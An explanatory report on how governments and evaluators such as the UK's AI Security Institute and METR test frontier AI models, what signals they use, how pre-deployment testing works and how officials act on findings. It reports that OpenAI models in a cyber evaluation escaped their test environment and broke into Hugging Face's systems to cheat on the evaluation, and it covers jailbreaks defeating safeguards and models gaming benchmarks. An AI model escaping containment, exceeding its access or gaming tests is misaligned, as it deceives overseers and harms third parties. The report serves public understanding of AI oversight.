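# How governments track frontier AI progress and respond to evaluators' findings

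## What evaluators measure and what governments can do with it

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than people can oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read the warning to a committee of MPs the next day and said he wanted the G20 countries to reach an accord on AI in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

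AISI is one of several teams that governments have built or funded since 2023 to test the most advanced AI models and report how fast their abilities grow. The reports go to ministers, agencies and legislators, who can choose whether to act on them. It is hard to establish how much the reports have shaped government decisions, because the same officials also deal with cyberattacks, company heads and voters.

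A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known American families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They run on servers controlled by their developers, who can watch for misuse or withdraw a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and run it, and no one can recall the copies. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to unreleased models. Tests of public models may therefore be some months behind the frontier.

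Most of the testing is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do rather than what it does in ordinary use. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation by an outside body before a model's release. Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. AISI's testers time how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system they tested remained open to some form of bypass, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Because safeguards do not reduce a model's capabilities, an attacker who gets past them can use those capabilities in full.

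### Who does the testing

An evaluator is any organization that tests AI models and reports what they can do. Evaluators differ a good deal in what information they can access and in what they could lose by reporting candidly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of DSIT and has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, and can compare a model's results with what the security services know about real attackers. Because the work is sensitive, the institute does not publish all its methods. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP),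 a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding at about $15 million for 2026 and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Government institutes have no AI product to sell, but CAISI needs a developer's agreement before it can test a closed model, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Non-profits face a similar problem. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California, takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, though companies give it access and computing credits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors,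 according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data and model architecture. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

Contractors do a defined job for whoever hires them. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to run evaluations and adversarial tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Its terms are much like a contractor's, since it has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Experts told Reuters they worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

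Developers' own teams see the most evidence and see it first, but they also have the clearest conflict of interest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most public information about AI's risks has come from the developers. Outside reviewers can reach a different judgment from much the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

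### The signals

Ministers care about real-world harm and benefit, which no laboratory test measures directly. Evaluators report seven main signals, all of which are proxies.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments turned first to this proxy for general capability because regulators can estimate it before anyone tests the model. The proxy becomes less reliable when developers learn to get more capability from each operation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models have been improving more quickly.

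A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with checkable answers. The score, usually the share the model gets right, is a proxy for knowledge or skill in one field. For example, AISI found that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Scores lose their meaning when a model has trained on material too close to the test. Benchmarks of good behaviour raise the same doubt. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them.

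The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Evaluators use the horizon as a proxy for how much work people can hand over without supervision, and they express its growth as a doubling time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to under five by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and one of five months by about 5.3.

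A cyber range is a simulated computer network that approximates a real organisation's, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by finding a way in, gaining privileges and moving from machine to machine. Capture-the-flag challenges are simpler tests that set one isolated puzzle at a time, and results on the two kinds of test can differ. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it found continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks.

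Novice trials measure how much a model helps someone without training. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare their success rates. The difference is a proxy for how many more people could do harm if they had the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares two such trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 54% of the model group did. In the other, 153 people did physical laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task.

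Incidents are events outside any planned measurement. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An incident is direct evidence that something can happen, but the number of known incidents is a poor proxy for how often it happens, because it depends on whether people notice and report them. After the Hugging Face incident, an MP writing for a House of Commons committee asked the British government what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate.

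The newest signal is how much AI contributes to AI research. It is a proxy for how close the field is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Evaluators' measures of this vary widely. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR used benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

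### Reading a test result

A test result is usually a lower bound on a model's ability. Evaluators have limited time and computing power, and a model often does better with more of both. The model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and a simple scaffold can make a strong model look weak. Finding the best setup takes experimentation, as IFP explains, and staff then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty question. AISI has more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, which it can run quickly before a release. Its researchers say such tests often miss the limit of what a model can do, so cyber and AI specialists also probe the model by hand to see how far it can get and how little human help it needs.

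A model's success on a task sets a lower bound on its ability only if the success was genuine. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get information that helped them cheat on their evaluation. A score from that run would have overstated their skill at the assigned tasks, though the break-in showed a skill that the tasks did not require.

Even an accurate score may overstate a model's real-world effects. A cyber range may have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and much real work has neither. In biology, someone with a written protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. CSIS therefore recommends asking how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. The same model may help a novice very little and a state laboratory a good deal, because they start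 with very different skills and resources. Errors in measuring a model's capabilities do not cancel out errors in predicting what follows when somebody uses it, and a policymaker with a single score cannot tell how large either error is.

### What a government can do with a finding

Publishing evaluators' findings is the weakest response. DSIT presented AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2025, as data for decision-makers and included no policy recommendations. Warning industry is a slightly stronger response because officials identify who is at risk. IFP reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting after the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that could carry out large cyberattacks on their own.

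A government can also find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker finds them. This is easier with access to the model, which the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked for Mythos weeks after its release. Officials therefore negotiate with developers for access, ideally before a model is released. Since June 2026, the United States has had a category for this purpose, the "covered frontier model", which applies to models whose cyber capability brings them into voluntary government review.

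Reporting duties are stronger because they do not require a new agreement each time. Their effect depends largely on who must report. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place the duty on the victims of attacks, requiring providers of essential services to report serious ones within 24 hours, according to ITPro. Requiring developers to report what a model did during a test would take a separate rule. The strongest response is to delay a release, limit it to approved customers or forbid it. With an open-weight model, any such restriction has to come before the parameters are public.

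Access, reporting and even a delayed release can rest on either a company's consent or the law. Under a voluntary arrangement the company can narrow the terms or leave, whereas a legal power lets the state compel an answer and penalise a refusal. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. When the chair of a Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Voluntary arrangements are not always weak, though, because a company that fears regulation or wants the government as a customer may agree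 to things it could refuse.

### Did the report influence the decision?

To judge whether an evaluator's report influenced a government's decision, it helps to ask whether the report came first, whether the decision-maker cited it, and whether another cause would explain the decision without it.

The order of events can be unclear, because AISI briefs officials privately and a minister may know a result well before the public does. A citation is better evidence, but politicians also cite reports that support what they had already decided to do, and a report from the government's own institute is convenient to cite. Other causes are usually the hardest to rule out. Burnham received AISI's letter before he spoke to MPs, and he quoted it to them. But he had also talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry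 offline the week before. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee behind a parliamentary report from a fortnight earlier, writes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the report had already set out many of the principles Burnham announced. In a case like this, the letter may have affected only the timing or wording of a decision that was coming anyway.

Some reports have led to nothing. According to IFP, the US government had more than a year of warning that models were nearing the ability to run large cyberattacks, but was still largely unprepared when Mythos arrived.

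## 2021 to 2023: computing power as the first signal

In 2021, two years before any government had a team testing frontier models, Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that states learn to measure AI progress themselves. They argued that officials lacked detailed, reliable and timely information about AI. Economic policymakers have inflation figures and road planners have traffic counts, but for AI, governments mostly convened experts as the need arose, which was slow and haphazard. For example, companies had already deployed facial recognition widely by the time officials had to decide what to do about it.

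Researchers already routinely published much of the missing information, including benchmark scores, dataset sizes and details of the computing power behind their results, but governments did not gather it systematically or bring it to decision-makers. Whittlestone and Clark cited, among other examples, a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST that tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. They wanted governments to do this kind of work continuously, on products that any customer could buy. They did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work, so their plan was much more limited than today's pre-deployment tests.

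Computing power took up only a small part of the proposal. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computation, a pattern that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had set out in a 2020 paper on "scaling laws". Whittlestone and Clark reasoned that by tracking where large amounts of compute were in use, a government could learn early which companies were likely to build highly capable systems. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would increasingly know things that officials did not, unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and industry would fund measurement that suited its own interests. They warned that even a government that built a measuring body could fail if the body had no link to particular policy decisions.

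### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model did far better than its predecessor on many professional and academic exams, but OpenAI withheld its size and training compute. Whittlestone and Clark had counted on the field to keep publishing such figures. A government that wanted them from a leading developer now had to request or require them. Britain requested access, while the United States required reports for a little over a year.

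The British government put an initial £100 million into an expert taskforce. Its first purpose, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. In June 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). That gave the taskforce the link to decision-makers that Whittlestone and Clark had thought essential, but it started with very little expertise. Hogarth recalls in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* finding just one AI researcher working for the technology department.

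On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In its first progress report, published that day, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Whittlestone and Clark had used almost the same image in 2021, but the phrase is common, so this is weak evidence that they influenced the taskforce. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had by then promised the taskforce's researchers deep access to their models. By the end of October the research team had tripled in size and the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to a second report by Hogarth (2023).

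The taskforce showed some of its work on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By the AI Safety Institute's count, 28 countries signed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (not including China), the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

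This group agreed that governments have a role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models for safety, which until then had been the responsibility of developers alone. According to the UK government's press release, the governments also hoped to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where relevant and work towards common standards. The agreement was not legally binding, so a company that later refused access would have broken only a political promise.

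The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a shared scientific report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it (UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023). Governments that disagreed about regulation could then start from the same account of the evidence. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

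### What American developers had to report

Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which was much more specific. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

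The order defined such models largely by what they could do. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

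Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's trained parameters, and how they were secured
- the results of adversarial testing, and what the company had done in response

Until NIST issued guidance on adversarial testing, the third report had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run those tests, and its reporting rules did not let officials delay or forbid a release.

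A definition based on capability is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore required the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain either number. One likely reason for the lower threshold is that biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but their capabilities are directly relevant to designing dangerous organisms.

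Owners of large computing clusters had to report as well, whatever they used them for. The line was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines in a single data centre with fast links between them. At full speed, such a cluster could pass the biological line in 17 minutes and perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. In practice, training might run at 40% of full speed, so reaching 10^26 would take about a month. An official who knew where these clusters were would have some idea who was able to train a reportable model, even if a developer had failed to declare one.

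The threshold was a provisional guess about where dangerous capabilities might begin. It did not come from a government evaluator's findings, because the United States had no AI safety institute when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

### Counting the operations

In December 2023 the European Union's negotiators agreed on a lower threshold for the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.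 The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate which side of these lines it falls on. The usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of training operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again, or four more operations, which makes six in all.

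A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens gives

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The same model would have passed the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to reach the American one.

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the active ones. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out operations from later rounds of training.

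### Why regulators chose compute

Compute is attractive as a signal mainly because governments can estimate it before training starts, when a developer has to decide on the size of the model and reserve the chips.

Large training runs are also hard to hide from a government that looks for them. A cluster at the American reporting threshold would have needed roughly 100,000 of the best AI chips available in 2023, and the chipmaker, the data centre's owner and the electricity supplier would have known about it. The executive order relied on this kind of knowledge when it directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

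A compute figure is also easy to check. An auditor needs records of the chips and how long they ran, whereas a capability evaluation takes specialists, time and considerable judgement. A high threshold also exempts small companies and universities, which cannot afford to reach it.

The worry behind these rules persists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that governments require reports on hardware stockpiles and on capabilities and incidents, which compute figures do not reveal.

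### What compute misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to stay under as training software improves, a trend tracked by the research group Epoch AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the European threshold. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister attributed the pace of AI progress partly to greater computing power and partly to innovations in model design.

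Another problem is that training compute does not measure a model's scaffold or the computing power used to run the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that capabilities and risks increasingly come from these sources. They expect rules based on a model's characteristics to date quickly, and they doubt that a regulator could easily keep the criteria current. They would instead regulate large AI developers as companies, much as the law covers banks and insurers. Regulators would not have to classify each model, but a rule aimed at big companies could miss a small one with an unusually efficient method.

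### Kaplan's disclosure

Until recently, outsiders could not easily tell how far this had gone because the leading developers kept their compute figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a scaling-law researcher who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

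This is strong evidence against relying on 10^26 alone. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure to define frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. The count for a single model includes little of that compute.

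His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Its proposal would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The proposal combines a compute threshold with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

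The figures come from Anthropic, and Kaplan's statement covers "most" models without naming them. But the company has no obvious reason to understate its compute here. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently.

The disclosure undermines the European threshold less, because a model can use well under 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25, as the 400-billion-parameter example does. Kaplan's statement also doesn't rule out that Anthropic's very largest models used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov noted on the forum LessWrong in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN had called the figures bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took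 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, he reasoned, matching it would still take about 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, and Nesov had overestimated the compute behind some earlier Claude models. If he is roughly right, compute can still help identify the strongest models, provided that regulators keep lowering the threshold.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a different early signal in November 2026. Pachocki suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, it tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does.

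*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better). A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, 149 against 137.

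Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. A cap on the first stage of training might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models.

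## 2024: governments begin testing models themselves

Training compute can suggest which models deserve attention, but someone still has to test those models to find out what they can do. UK AISI used compute this way in its first year. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that staff looked for models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using scaling laws as a rough guide, and then tested them.

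### Two institutes without legal powers

In November 2023, ministers turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into AISI and gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that AISI would not be a regulator, designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money. AISI also got priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers.

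The UK's AISI had about two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It had more than 30 in May, when it announced an office in San Francisco. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

The American institute had much less money. It launched in February 2024 as part of the standards agency NIST, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year. President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of their own safety tests, but not to give the government a model to test.

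Both institutes therefore had to ask companies for access to their models. AISI relied on promises that companies had made to the taskforce and at Bletchley, and it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced that it had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In return, it would work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

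British officials thought that companies came forward because AISI was "world leading", according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). This explanation is flattering but has some truth to it, because AISI's links with the security services offered companies something they could not get elsewhere. Developers probably also hoped that cooperation would make binding rules less likely.

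The two governments had already agreed to work together in a memorandum that their technology and commerce secretaries signed on 1 April 2024. The British minister told the UK Parliament that the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluation and jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and passed the results to the American institute, which did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic.

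### How a pre-deployment test works

AISI begins a test by negotiating access with the developer. It wants the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task). Without this access, testers may conclude that a model can't do a task when it is only refusing to.

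AISI also has secrets of its own to protect. It seeks guarantees that a developer will not log its questions, since a company that kept them could end up training on them. Inside the institute, staff use code names for each company and exercise, and only people on a named list can see the material.

In 2024 AISI concentrated on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. It picked areas where the potential harm was greatest and where a government had expertise that other evaluators lacked. For each area, staff tried to map the steps by which a capability could lead to real harm, because test scores are hard to interpret without knowing those steps.

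AISI prepares its tests and drafts its report before it receives the model. This saves time later and makes it harder for testers to adjust their questions to fit the model's answers.

The first tests are automated. In a typical cyber task, the model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated machine and sends back the output. The model then chooses its next command, and this continues until it submits the flag or runs out of steps.

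The institutes usually gave a model ten attempts at each cyber task and counted the task as solved if one attempt worked. They reasoned that an attacker can often see whether an attack has succeeded and try again if it has not. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

When a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would solve it about 65% of the time. Readers who treat this score as a measure of reliability will overestimate the model.

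Before the scored run, testers try to draw out the model's full ability. They give it practice tasks and read the logs for failures with trivial causes, such as a badly formatted command. Then they change the instructions or tools and try again. They keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones, since tuning the setup on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

Experts who probe a model by hand can help it past an obstacle, as a real attacker could. If the model fails a hacking task, a tester may describe the weakness in the target system and see whether the model can then exploit it. The tester can also edit the model's commands when it gets stuck.

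AISI planned to use quick automated tests to decide where to run slower ones. The automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one or two weeks of tests with more manual work. A large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of expert testing, possibly including trials with human volunteers. AISI called the scheme a work in progress and did not know how often a model would pass the quick tests but still have a dangerous ability that only the slower ones would reveal.

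Finally, testers compare the scores with those of people and of models already on the market. If a public model can do the same things, releasing the new one adds less risk. The developer gets the findings before the release, and the public gets some of them afterwards. The institutes published their results four weeks after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did.

### The first public results

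UK AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covered five models already on the market and identified them only by colours. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to name them. Each developer received detailed findings about its own model, but a business choosing between the five could not tell which results belonged to which model.

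The models did best on science questions. AISI had experts write more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology, and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Most of the models did about as well as human specialists who had web access and up to an hour per question. An AI system graded the answers. Less than 1% of the time, it marked an answer correct that human graders had marked incorrect, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the humans, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

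Hacking was harder for the models. The most capable ones solved more than half of 83 challenges meant for high school students, but made little progress on 12 meant for university students. On software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, the two best models succeeded 20–40% of the time. Neither finished any of the longer tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. They often planned well at first, but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

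AISI tested the safeguards of four of the models and found them all weak. Using simple attacks, testers got each model to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers could be accurate too.

Some of these limits did not last long. The AI Security Institute found that by 2025 the best models could complete some cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

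### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

That autumn, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with public ones. The main scores below, in per cent, come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

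| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best public model compared | o1 | Best public model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

In the test of improving other AI models, 0 means no improvement and 100 means the most that humans had achieved.

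Most of the gaps are too small to mean much. AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested Claude, so 36% against 29% is five tasks against four. With so few tasks, the standard error on a score of 36% is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 14) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap. The upgraded Claude was also the model that scored 46% in the o1 comparison a month later. Its score had therefore risen by ten points, though the first test used a pre-release version and the second counted 13 apprentice-level tasks instead of 14.

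o1 differed most clearly from the other models on the American hacking challenges, where it solved every challenge that any of them solved, plus three more. All three were in cryptography, so the advance was narrow, and the institutes judged o1 to be largely on a par with existing models.

In biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did worse than human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, gene cloning and scientific figures, and roughly matched them on data tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts once it had software for analysing them. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note in their technical report on Claude that real users often have such software, so a test without it can understate the risk. The test did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, and AISI withheld its own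 biology results for both models.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The UK's AISI added some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

### What there was no time to do

The o1 test shows how a short testing period limits what evaluators can learn. The early version they received often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software and ran all the tests, then fixed some of the further problems they found and ran everything again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledge in their technical report on o1 that a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

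AISI could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber ability in the time it had. It tried only one basic scaffold, although stronger ones existed. Only two of its tasks were at expert level, and none were at the level of state hackers. It left trials with human users for later. The version of o1 it tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

Limited spending also constrained the tests. In both exercises, the institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks.

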